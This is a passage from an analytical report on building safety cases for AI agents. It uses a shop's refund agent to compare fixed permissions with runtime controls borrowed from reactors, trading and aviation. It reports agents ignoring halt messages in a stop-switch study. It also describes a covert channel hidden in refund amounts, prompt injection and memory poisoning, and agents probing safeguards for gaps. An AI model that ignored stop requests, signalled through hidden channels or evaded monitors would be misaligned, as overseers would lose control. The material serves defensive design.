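Carlsmith's argument is most relevant to the claim that the reviewer knows every effect. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and can't easily use its known mechanics to rule out particular outcomes. Tic-tac-toe on paper is not rich, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But a computer that plays tic-tac-toe is part of the physical world and could in principle have effects outside the game.

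An AI can surprise people without being smarter than they are. Arbital points out that a less competent AI may search a part of the domain that humans handle badly. A more advanced AI may also use facts that people don't know. Someone from the 11th century, for example, would not realize from a sketch of an air conditioner that it could cool a house.

For the refund agent, this means that "at most $2,000 leaves the account" is a much better supported claim than "at most $2,000 of harm results." The first depends on the provider's ledger, which a reviewer can understand and test. The second also depends on what people do because of the refunds, which is harder to understand and test. Even without free-form text, the agent can send a customer about 12 bits of information per refund by choosing among 5,000 possible amounts. That hardly matters for today's refund agents, but an agent working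 with an accomplice could use the amounts as a code. The shop can remove most of this channel by allowing only full or half refunds, up to the $50 limit.

Stronger agents also threaten enforcement. The Lean bugs existed before AI models became good at finding them, and the payment provider's software may have bugs too. A safety case written for one model therefore needs review when the shop installs a more capable one, even if the permissions stay the same.

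Another way to keep the effects known is to limit the AI's abilities as well as its permissions. Proponents of this approach, called bounded AI, want systems strong enough in one field to be very useful but too weak elsewhere to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. A model for designing drugs doesn't need to know about politics, so its developers could leave politics out of its training. They would also limit its effects inside and outside its field, and the less certain they were of those limits, the more they would need a way to interrupt the system.

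Static bounds are enough only where people understand the field well enough to predict the possible damage. Automated research on AI safety doesn't meet this condition as a whole, though some of its subtasks might. Static bounds are also difficult to use where the same ability can help and harm. In psychotherapy, for example, an AI able to change a patient's beliefs could change them for the worse.

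Part of the case for bounded AI was that models in early 2025 had very uneven abilities. That is weak support, since nobody designed the gaps in their abilities as safeguards and the next model may not have them. But limiting a model's abilities is still useful to the shop, because a small model that can only sort requests into "refund" and "pass to an employee" would be easier to analyze than a general-purpose language model.

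### Showing the agent fewer tools

A shop that needs a general-purpose model can still give it fewer permissions at any one time. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a method called risk-aware causal gating, which hides risky tools until the task requires them and a trusted source has authorized their use. At step t, the agent can use only the tools in this set:

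Vₜ = {u ∈ Fₜ : ρ(u) = low ∨ α(u) ⊆ sₜ}

The method gives each step a weight plus a penalty for its risk, and chooses the path to the goal with the lowest total. It may therefore take a longer route to avoid a dangerous tool. At each point, the agent can use only the next tools on that path whose required facts are already on record. If no trusted source can supply a missing authorization, the tool stays hidden and the system asks for human help.

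If a customer only wants to know when a parcel will arrive, the refund agent would never see the refund tool. If the customer is returning a lamp, the tool would appear once the warehouse recorded the return.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 tasks with a library of 100 tools. Their test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool required. For 80 of the tasks, they also planted instructions in three different wordings:

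| Tools shown to the agent | Average number of risky tools visible | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Tools matching keywords in the request | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next tools needed, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware gating | 0.18 | 0% |

The agent completed every task under all five methods. Iyer and Babu then repeated the last two methods with seven language models, and the results were 25% and 0% for every model. The identical results suggest that the test measured which tools were visible, not how well the models resisted attacks. The models had very few tools to choose from, and the test software forced most of the models to pick one.

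The perfect score also depends on several assumptions:

- Attackers can't forge authorization. When Iyer and Babu let planted text set the authorization facts, the success rate rose from 0% to 25%.
- The authorization means something. In the benchmark, reading an email is the step that establishes approval to delete it, which would be a weak safeguard in practice.
- Approvals don't go stale. The formal model only ever adds facts to sₜ, so an approval never lapses.
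- The tasks are realistic. Iyer and Babu wrote them all, and they have not yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

The gate is also a runtime control, and it doesn't check the values in a call to an authorized tool or detect dangerous combinations. If each authorization applied to one order, the gate could limit the refund agent to orders with a recorded return or lost parcel, instead of the 200,000 it can reach now. But once the tool appeared, the agent could refund $50 on a $12 mug, so the shop would still need the $2,000 balance to limit total refunds.

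## How established safety cases pair fixed limits with runtime controls

An agent that fails the six conditions needs more than fixed permissions. Reactors, trading systems and aircraft would also fail these conditions, because each can do serious harm while running as approved. Engineers and regulators in those fields set fixed limits and also require equipment or people to act while the system runs.

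### Nuclear power

Every US reactor license includes technical specifications, which state the limits and conditions for running the plant. Under *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), the specifications come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications impose that pressure as a limit.

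Four of the rule's requirements have rough equivalents for the refund agent:

| Requirement | At a reactor | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | A value that protects the barriers holding back radioactivity | The shop can afford to lose $2,000 |
| Limiting safety system setting | The value at which automatic protection acts | The total at which the gateway stops refunds |
| Limiting condition for operation | The minimum equipment performance for safe running | No refunds while the counter is down |
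| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibration and inspections | A regular test that the gateway refuses refunds above the total |

If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator has to shut the reactor down, notify the NRC and wait for its permission to restart. The automatic protection should prevent this by correcting the problem before the plant reaches the limit. It therefore has to act early enough to allow for delays. As a simple model:

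S ≤ L − r × d

Here S is the setting, L is the safety limit, r is the fastest rate at which the quantity can rise, and d is the delay before the protection takes effect. Suppose the shop's limit is $2,000, the agent can refund $50 a second, and the running total lags by 30 seconds, as Stripe's card totals can. The gateway would have to stop refunds when the total showed $500. If the gateway instead adds each refund to the total before allowing it, there is no delay and the setting can be the full $2,000.

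The safety limit establishes how much the barriers can withstand, but automatic protection is needed to stop the pressure from rising. Engineers need the limit to choose the setting for that protection. They also need the tests, because without them a broken sensor may go unnoticed until the plant needs it. If the protection doesn't work as required, the operator has to take action, which may include shutting down the plant.

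Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, another reactor rule, includes something closer to a static bound. It requires limits on the amount of radioactive material that could cause an unacceptable release in an accident. A plant can't release material it doesn't have, just as an agent can't spend more than its prepaid balance. But a useful reactor needs a lot of radioactive material, and Part 53 also requires operating limits and equipment conditions.

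### Trading

Before 2010, some US brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange without checks by the broker. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) explains why the SEC banned this. A faulty program could send 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

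The resulting Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires controls that reject two kinds of order before they reach the market:

- Orders that would take a customer or the broker over a credit or capital threshold set in advance. The threshold is fixed, but the check needs a running total.
- Orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. A memoryless rule can check the size of one order, but it can't recognize a duplicate.

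Surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. With limited exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the checks, so it can't rely on a customer's promise to be careful. The broker must also review the checks at least once a year. The rule doesn't guarantee that the controls work, and it was already in force when Knight Capital lost over $460 million in 2012.

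The US rule doesn't mention a stop switch, but the EU's technical standard for algorithmic trading, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires one. Firms must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and must be able to shut down a trading program without disrupting the market.

A stop switch can't undo completed trades, so the standard also requires limits that act earlier. Before using a program, a firm must set limits on its positions, the number of products and markets it trades in, and the price, value and number of its orders. Another control switches the system off after the program has applied a strategy a preset number of times, and it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. While the program runs, the trader in charge and a risk control function that doesn't report to that trader must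 both watch it in real time.

The fixed limits set the amount of risk the firm has agreed to take, and the counters keep its trading within that amount. Human monitoring alone would be too slow in the SEC's two-minute example, but people may notice harm that nobody anticipated when setting the limits. For example, trading can stay within the limits and still disrupt a stressed market, as the sell order in the Flash Crash may have done. The introduction to the European Commission's regulation states that different types of risk need different types of control.

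A February 2026 briefing by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), available from the Dutch regulator AFM, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. Traders can't override a hard block on their own and must not be able to get around it by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Preventing this requires a record of earlier orders, just as the shop needs one to stop eight $50 refunds on the same $400 order. A soft block has a lower threshold and gives a warning the trader can dismiss. Several warnings together should prompt monitoring staff to investigate.

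ESMA also warns that small adjustments to an AI trading system can add up to a large change that nobody has tested. A shop that rewrites its agent's instructions every week runs the same risk.

### Aviation

Aircraft certification normally requires evidence that each part will work as designed. Nobody can produce that evidence for some complex software, including programs that keep learning in flight. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets an aircraft use such software anyway. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its main parts. A complex controller normally flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety rule. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simple backup controller.

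According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a main controller that performs well over a wide range of conditions and a second controller, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within limits that suited the earlier design.

*Certified Control* explains the switch using two sets of states. The safe region contains no accidents. The recovery region is a smaller set inside it, from which the simple controller can always keep the aircraft safe. The complex controller may continue as long as:

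Reach(x, δ) ⊆ R

Here x is the aircraft's current state and δ is the time until the monitor can next act. Reach(x, δ) is every state the complex controller could bring about by then, and R is the recovery region. For example, a drone flying at 20 meters per second that can brake at 4 meters per second squared needs 50 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone could travel another 10 meters between checks. The monitor must therefore take over at least 60 meters from the edge of the permitted area.

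The boundary defines where the drone may fly but doesn't make it turn back. The switch can turn it back, but only if someone has worked out in advance where braking has to begin.

ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for systems of this kind. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe a draft of its second edition, which they helped to write. For each situation in which the complex controller will operate, the designer needs a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer must develop it or forbid operation in that situation. The monitor, switch and recovery function must meet the level of assurance that the complex controller would have needed, so the same standard of evidence applies to simpler parts.

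One example is a German cargo drone that flies only over unpopulated areas. If it leaves its permitted area, the safety system ends the flight.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) lets developers upgrade the complex part of a system with little change to the original approval. This would suit agents, whose models change often. According to the standard, though, the approach won't fit every case.

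For the refund agent, the simple controller could be a program that stops the agent and passes the case to an employee. But refunds and emails can't be reliably undone, so the monitor has to act before each one goes out.

### Machinery

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, tells designers to reduce risk in a fixed order:

1. Inherently safe design, such as using less force or removing a sharp edge.
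2. Safeguards, such as a fixed guard or a light beam that stops the machine when someone reaches in. An emergency stop is an additional measure at this stage.
3. Information for users, such as warnings and instructions.

This order supports static bounds wherever feasible, because a measure such as a weak motor works even if every sensor fails. For the refund agent, sending refunds only to the card originally charged is a design measure, and a refund counter is a safeguard. An instruction in the prompt is more like a warning label, because the agent may ignore it.

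A saw has to cut, so its designer can't remove the danger from the blade. The design removes or reduces some dangers, and safeguards deal with what remains. A guard alone would be a poor choice if the designer could have removed a danger, because guards can break and people sometimes take them off.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend a similar order for AI. Developers should eliminate a hazard if they can, then reduce its likelihood or severity. Someone responsible for the remaining risk then decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

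### How to write the argument

A safety case has to explain how the limits and controls work together. For the redesigned refund agent, part of the case might read:

- **Claim:** The agent can't send more than $2,000 in undeserved refunds.
- **Argument:** All refunds come from one account that holds $2,000. The provider rejects any refund that the balance can't cover, and nobody adds money.
- **Evidence:** The provider's terms, a test with several requests arriving together, and a list of everyone who can add money.

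A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize an AI safety case that goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A shop would make the same mistake if it presented its policy file as evidence that its agent is harmless without explaining why the file supports that claim.

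A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can target any of the three parts:

- The claim may be false. Bank records show that the agent sent $2,300 in undeserved refunds.
- The argument may not establish the claim. Someone discovers a script that adds money to the account every night.
- The evidence may be unreliable. The shop ran its test on the provider's practice system, which handles simultaneous requests differently from the live one.

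Reviewers should look for defeaters on purpose and record the answer to each. If they can't answer one, the case should say so.

An agent can cause unacceptable harm even if the shop authorized every action it took. For example, it could issue undeserved refunds all weekend while the gateway logs correctly record that every refund was within the rules. The simple argument for static bounds fails in this case because it infers from authorization alone that the agent won't cause unacceptable harm.

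### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review (2009) found that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had missed a serious fire hazard in its design. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, many of the people involved assumed they were safe. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and left many hazards unresolved.

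Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only confirm what people already believe. A safety case based on permissions could easily become such a document. The $50 limit is precise and easy to check, so a reviewer may spend the available time confirming it. If everyone assumes that an authorized agent is safe, they might never think to ask what 200,000 authorized refunds would cost.

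### Inability arguments for AI

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system can't cause a particular harm, for example because the model doesn't know how to carry out a serious cyberattack. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written a template for the cyberattack case. The main evidence comes from tests in which people try to get the model to show the dangerous ability.

Static bounds support a different claim. The refund agent's model may be able to write malicious software, but the agent has no tool for running it. This is closer to what AI researchers call a control argument, in which safety depends on measures around the model. A new model can invalidate a claim about what the model can do, while a new tool or a bug in the gateway can invalidate a claim about what the agent can do in this shop.

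A safety case can use both fixed limits and runtime controls. If a shop gives a small model few permissions, a mistake in the gateway may do less damage because the model can't exploit it well. But the case should state which claim each piece of evidence supports, because a test of the gateway doesn't show what the model could do with another tool.

### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case that is sound at launch can become unsound later. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, building on earlier work in safety engineering. In a dynamic case, some claims depend on measurements that continue after launch, and a bad result triggers a review.

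Suppose the shop claims, based on a monthly sample, that fewer than 1% of refunds are undeserved. If the figure rises to 3%, the claim is no longer true and someone has to revise the safety case. The shop could also have the gateway lower the refund limit automatically, which would make the measurement part of a runtime control.

Lee and colleagues, whose January 2026 approach builds on this idea, explain that traditional cases rely on predictable systems, in which the same input gives the same output and engineers can list the likely failures. Once reviewers accept such a case, it largely stands until the design changes. Developers of AI models, by contrast, discover many abilities only after training. There may also be no agreed correct answer to test against, so reviewers often have to compare the system with whatever it replaces. The shop could compare the undeserved refunds the agent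 approves with those its employees used to approve.

One paper provides templates for different kinds of claim, argument and evidence in a safety case, along with patterns for common problems such as model updates. It illustrates them with a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. The example can show how to organize a case, but it isn't evidence that cases written this way prevent more harm.

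Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases start too late. Most of these cases justify releasing a finished model, whereas safety engineers begin during design and continue until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence.

This criticism applies well to permissions. The best time to ask whether the refund agent needs free-form email is before anyone builds it. But a shop that buys access to a model has no say in how the developer trained it, so the shop's safety case can cover only its own decisions and whatever the developer discloses. The worked example by Feakins and colleagues also has placeholders such as "X%" instead of results, so it shows how to structure an argument across a model's life, but not that developers could find strong enough evidence for it.

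### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is an international report on AI safety research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2026 edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, adds a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

Its first principle is least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. Traditionally, someone sets these permissions once. Bengio and colleagues say an agent should have the minimum for its current task and context, and its permissions should change as the task does. If the agent needs more access, someone has to authorize it explicitly, even if the agent received broader permissions at launch.

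One example is Iyer and Babu's method, which hides risky tools until a task requires them, though its approvals never expire. Under this principle, the refund agent should also lose access to the refund tool once it has sent the refund.

Other principles call for further runtime controls:

- Developers and deployers should test for failures that arise when agents interact, even if each agent passed its own tests.
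- Something independent of the agent should check whether it still behaves as it did when it was approved. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may drift, or an attacker may plant false information in its memory.
- People should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse what the agent does, through mechanisms that it can't tamper with. They should also have milder options than a full stop, such as slowing the agent down.

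The companion report describes least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement between governments and companies, although it isn't yet an enforceable regulation. Methods for groups of agents are less mature. The agreement on least privilege is good evidence that experts don't consider permissions set once at launch to be enough, but it doesn't show how well the alternatives work. Permissions that change with the task also depend on the task being identified correctly. If a model identifies the task, a misleading email could cause it to grant too much access.

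### How well the comparison holds

An AI agent might look for gaps in its operators' safeguards, which a reactor doesn't do even though it can behave in ways its operators don't expect. The agent might do this because an attacker has manipulated it or because a gap helps it finish its task.

Combining several safeguards protects less against an agent that can keep trying than against random accidents. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of dangerous situations, and their failures are independent. About one in 10,000 random accidents gets past both. An agent that tries 10,000 different dangerous sequences has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that gets past both. If it learns from each refusal, it may need far fewer attempts.

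The older methods also need a clear line between safe and unsafe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), a study of self-driving cars, describes this as a requirement of the Simplex architecture. The study's monitor predicts where the other car could go by assuming that it keeps the same speed and direction for a short time. That assumption may be reasonable for a moment on the road, but it would be a poor one for a person trying to cheat a shop. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each use. An agent with hundreds of tools could need many such rules.

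Some of these methods also allow for an untrusted part that is hostile, not just faulty. *S3A* (2012) applies the Simplex architecture to a controller infected with malware. The safe controller and the switch run on separate hardware, and the monitor tracks both the physical system's state and how long the infected controller's tasks take. Simplex can protect against a hostile controller because its guarantee depends on the recovery region, not on the controller's intentions. The guarantee still requires engineers to know which states are recoverable and to measure the system's state reliably.

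Trading is probably the closest comparison, because it also involves people who look for ways around the rules. ESMA's warning about sliced orders and the EU's requirement to watch for market manipulation both address this behavior. But the credit and capital limits mainly control how much a firm can lose, and they do much less to prevent the harm it may do to others in the market.

The shop's problem is easier than the pilot's in one respect, because the refund agent can stop at almost any moment and leave customers to wait for an employee. An aircraft must keep flying until it lands, so it needs a backup that can fly it.

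The comparison therefore works well for the refund agent's spending. The shop can measure the total exactly, refuse a refund before it goes out, and stop safely when the money is gone. It works poorly for the agent's emails, because no instrument measures whether a customer has been misled.

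## Choose runtime controls and write the combined case

The prepaid design would leave most customer service to employees, so suppose the shop keeps the original refund agent instead. The agent can reach all 200,000 orders and write its own emails. Machinery standards put design changes before safeguards, and the shop follows that order by sending refunds only to the card originally charged. It then adds a runtime control for each gap that the fixed rules leave:

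| Gap | Control | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | One counter for all copies of the agent, which stops refunds at $2,000 in any 24 hours, and a limit on emails to each customer | A slow leak below the cap |
| Timing | A fresh check of the return, the card and the delivery record as each refund goes out | A change that nobody has recorded |
| Content | Templates for routine emails, and a reader for the rest | A false statement that the reader believes |
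| Order and combinations | Rules that depend on earlier steps, and comparisons between runs | A combination that nobody thought of |
| Inaction | An alert for each overdue refund | An alert that nobody answers |
| Whatever gets through | A stop switch, and a delay during which the shop can cancel refunds | Emails, which the shop can't take back |

### Detection time and the daily cap

If the agent sends one $50 refund per second and the shop takes five minutes to notice and stop it, 300 refunds go out and the shop loses $15,000. Five minutes is optimistic. Knight Capital took 45 minutes, and a delay that long would cost the shop $135,000.

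A rate limit gives people time to intervene. At one refund per minute, a five-minute delay in stopping the agent costs $250. But if nobody is watching between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can still send 3,780 refunds, worth $189,000.

A daily cap of $2,000 works even if nobody notices a problem. The agent can reach it in 40 seconds by issuing 40 refunds, so an employee with a stop switch would probably act too late. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can send $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, so the cap should apply to any 24-hour period.

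An agent that sends $2,000 in undeserved refunds every day costs the shop $730,000 a year without exceeding the daily cap. The shop would probably notice, because customers who deserved refunds would get nothing and complain. A more realistic danger is that the agent sends undeserved refunds using only the unused part of the cap. If the shop owes customers $1,200 on an ordinary day, the agent can send $800 a day in undeserved refunds, or $292,000 a year, without delaying anyone else's refund. A lower cap limits this loss but blocks deserved refunds on busy days.

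The shop therefore also needs regular reconciliation, in which an employee compares the provider's list of refunds with records that the agent can't change, such as warehouse returns and delivery data. If reconciliation finds the leak the first time, the most the shop can lose is:

E = C × (D + d)

Here C is the daily cap, D is the number of days between reconciliations, and d is the number of days needed to finish one and act on it. With a weekly reconciliation that takes a day, the shop can lose $16,000. If each weekly check has a 50% chance of finding the leak, four checks in a row will miss one leak in 16, and by then it could have cost $56,000.

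Some undeserved refunds can't be checked against warehouse records. If a customer says a lamp broke and the shop lets them keep it, the warehouse has no record that would show whether the claim was true. The employee can instead ask a sample of customers for photos, or check whether the share of orders refunded for damage has risen since the agent took over.

### Counters that survive failures and new sessions

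A counter needs a rule for failed requests. The provider may have sent the money and then lost the connection, so restoring the $50 to the budget could let the agent pay twice. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that counts each attempt against a quota before the tool runs and never reverses the count. An outage can therefore use up a day's quota without any refunds going out, but the agent can't exceed the limit by retrying.

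Agenra is a language for writing such rules, with a central checker written in Lean and proofs about how it behaves. In the main example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The email's text must come from the program that removes private fields, and the address must come from a designated directory. The agent can't meet the condition on the text by typing identical text, because the checker tracks which earlier call produced it. The checker also compares the proposed address with the one the directory returned.

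The system can also check whether a change to the rules breaks existing work. Suppose an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second, and someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A before B, the checker uses up the first permission that matches, so the agent can no longer delete B. The change also lets the agent delete A twice, which the original rules forbade.

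Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 rule changes to test this. The checker certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. But a certified change may still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two passed the check, and the agent could then send a second email if someone approved it.

The evidence from live agents is more limited. One small model sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks without a guard and in none with Agenra, but a simpler guard written by hand for the task also stopped every attempt. The proofs assume that the system handles one call at a time, so a shop with ten copies of its agent would have to send every copy's refund requests through a single queue.

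Many safeguards also lose their records when a new task begins. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a check misses 5% of attacks and its misses are independent, an agent attacked once in each of 14 runs has a 51% chance of letting at least one attack through (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Carrying over a risk score that fades doesn't solve this, because an attacker can wait for the score to drop. If it halves after every quiet run, it falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in four runs.

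Once their system, LoopHarness, records a clear violation of its rules on admission, memory or authorization, it stops the score from fading. In tests, attacks that exploited information carried between runs succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4–97.6% of the time against the comparison systems. These attacks targeted exactly the information that the comparison systems don't retain, so the gap would probably be smaller for a mix of ordinary attacks.

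The shop should still start a new session for each customer so that one customer's data doesn't reach another. The agent can forget the earlier session as long as the gateway keeps its own record of refunds, refusals and disclosures.

### Approvals for one exact refund

For large or unusual refunds, the shop may want an employee's approval. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, tie each approval to one exact action. The system works roughly like this for a refund:

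1. The employee approves a particular amount, order and card.
2. The system reserves one use of that approval and issues a permit that works once.
3. The program that holds the payment password claims the permit and checks that the approval is still valid.
4. As the refund goes out, the system compares the request with the approved one and checks the provider's current records.
5. If the provider's reply never arrives, the approval stays used. The system allows a replacement only after the provider confirms that the first refund didn't happen and can no longer go through.

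The last step matters most with a provider like Stripe, which allows several partial refunds on one payment, so a retry without that step could refund a customer twice. Some providers don't support the confirmation this step needs, and without it the case has to wait for an employee.

Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials against Stripe's test system, and all produced the expected result. They also submitted 44 attacks directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed 44 matching legitimate requests.

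The models completed far fewer ordinary tasks with AID-Guard. One completed 20 of 48, against 41 without it, and another completed 25 instead of 42. Most of the additional failures came from calls whose details didn't match the approved ones. In a later test, letting each approval cover a range of values and be used three times raised completions from 12 to 22 for the first model and from 17 to 26 for the second, with no harmful actions in 864 attack runs. Actions also took a median of 6.8 seconds with the prototype and 2.9 seconds without it, a delay that hardly matters for a refund.

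These tests took the approved actions from the benchmark's correct answers. They show that the system enforces a good approval, but if a shop employee approved a forged complaint, the system would carry out the undeserved refund exactly as approved. Shajari adds the sensible default of refusing an approval if the gateway can't verify one of the version numbers attached to it.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

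Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, enforce the order of an agent's actions and the data that passes between them. A rule for the refund agent could look like this:

read_order@o . read_return@r . send_refund(amount=PREDICATE(at_most_price))

The dots mean "then", and @o stores the order under the name o. PREDICATE runs a short piece of code, which here checks that the refund is no more than the order's price. Further checks could require that the order number is the same throughout and that the return is complete. The gateway would refuse a refund if the agent hadn't first read the order and the return.

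Sapien is meant for general-purpose assistants, whose permitted actions depend on what the user asks for. A language model therefore writes new rules for each task. It reads the user's request and tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so planted text can't influence the rules. If the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list on a website, Sapien writes the rest of the rules after the agent fetches the list.

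Tiffany and colleagues tested the worst case. They assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, then checked whether the rules allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that the rules made impossible, compared with a simple list of allowed tools for each task:

| Test | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
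| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. The refund agent has the same problem, since the shop can't take away its refund tool. On Toolathlon, rules with memory did much better than a list of tools, but about a third of the attacks on the full set remained possible.

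More than 80% of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, which code can't check, and the agent had usually written that text. Sapien can use a separate model to check one narrow point, such as whether an email accurately summarizes a document. That model receives only the email and the document, and even if one of them causes a wrong answer, the other rules still determine who receives the email. The worst-case test assumed that attackers made this model answer wrongly every time, so it doesn't measure how much these checks help in practice.

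Agents with Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as agents without it. Writing the rules took an average of 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. The refund agent does only one job, so the shop could avoid this delay by writing the sequence once and having a person review it.

Sapien doesn't control when a permitted call happens, and its rules cover one task at a time. The shop therefore still needs the fresh checks and has to compare runs to find out whether the agent's replies reveal a private fraud note. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that a monitor, however capable, flags attacks and normal work equally often if everything it observes looks the same in both.

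### A good score shouldn't offset a failed check

The gateway now has several checks to combine. If it adds up their risk scores and refuses a refund only when the total is too high, it can approve a refund that one check rates as very risky. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, criticizes an example from a vendor's documentation in which a message is quarantined when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message judged 85% likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other two probabilities are zero, so it isn't quarantined.

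Zabolotnii proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, under which an agent may act only if every mandatory check passes:

Permit = [δ = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Here δ is the next step the policy has chosen, and each g is a check whose result is pass (1), fail (0) or unknown. An unknown result blocks the action, as a failure does. For the refund agent, a missing return blocks the refund even if the card has no fraud alert. The contract also specifies what happens after a failure, such as trying again or asking a human. If no qualified person can answer in time, the action waits or stops. An approval lapses if the context, the rules, the software or the proposed action changes before the agent acts.

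In a test on 174 invented coding cases, the vendor's weights let through 56 of the 63 actions that the system should have blocked outright. Neither the strict rule nor a weighted sum with better settings let any through. Zabolotnii proves that for yes-or-no signals, the two methods agree on every case when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, so that any one signal is enough to refuse. The shop can therefore use scores if it sets the threshold this way.

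The zero also depended on who wrote the cases. Zabolotnii had changed the checks after seeing what they missed in this set. When a model from another company wrote a new set without seeing the checks, the strict rule missed 16 of 62, even after Zabolotnii excluded two errors in the test setup and faults that the checks weren't designed to catch. In a later test, an ordinary system with the same memory and rules made the same decisions as the contract on all 72 attempted actions. The contract is a clear way to write down a policy, but these tests don't show that it is safer than another system with the same checks.

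### Stopping the agent and reversing its actions

A stop switch has to work without the agent's cooperation. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) sent agents a message during a task telling them to halt. Two OpenAI models ignored it in all 40 runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80%. In a test on six models, software that ended the run when it detected the message worked in all 120 runs, compared with 23% when agents only received the request. The study used old models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may obey more often, but a shop has little reason to rely on that.

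Stopping the agent's software may not stop actions already under way. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six popular frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause an agent until a human approves an action, but in all five, another action from the same step could run during the pause. If the refund agent requested two refunds together, one could go out while the employee was still considering the other. Some frameworks also let an action finish after someone had canceled the run.

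In 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, an action went ahead during a pause. On more natural tasks from another benchmark, models made their changes one at a time, so the problem didn't arise. A gate outside the framework blocked every failure that Khan measured, provided all actions passed through it. The shop's gateway can serve as this gate if it holds pending refunds itself.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a practical test for a stop control. After a stop, no new tool call should start, open approval requests should disappear, and helper agents should stop. The tester presses stop at each stage of a task and repeats the riskiest stages 30 times, because some failures depend on split-second timing. One of the paper's own stop tests failed once in ten rounds, and nobody found the cause.

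*From Agent Traces to Trust* finds that most systems concentrate on detecting or blocking unsafe behavior, although agents also need ways to undo it. The shop can't easily recover a refund from a customer's card, but it can hold every refund for an hour before sending it. The daily cap lets the agent queue up to 40 refunds, and an alert when the agent reaches the cap gives an employee most of an hour to cancel them. The fresh check of the card and the return should come at the end of the hour, because a check at the start would be an hour old when the refund is sent. Similarly, AISI's move to monitor its tests while they run will help only if someone can act before the harm is done.

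### The runtime-contract argument

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, argue that safety should come from the software around a model and that training can't provide enough of it. The preventive half of their contract blocks dangerous actions, and the evidential half requires proof from outside the model before a task counts as finished.

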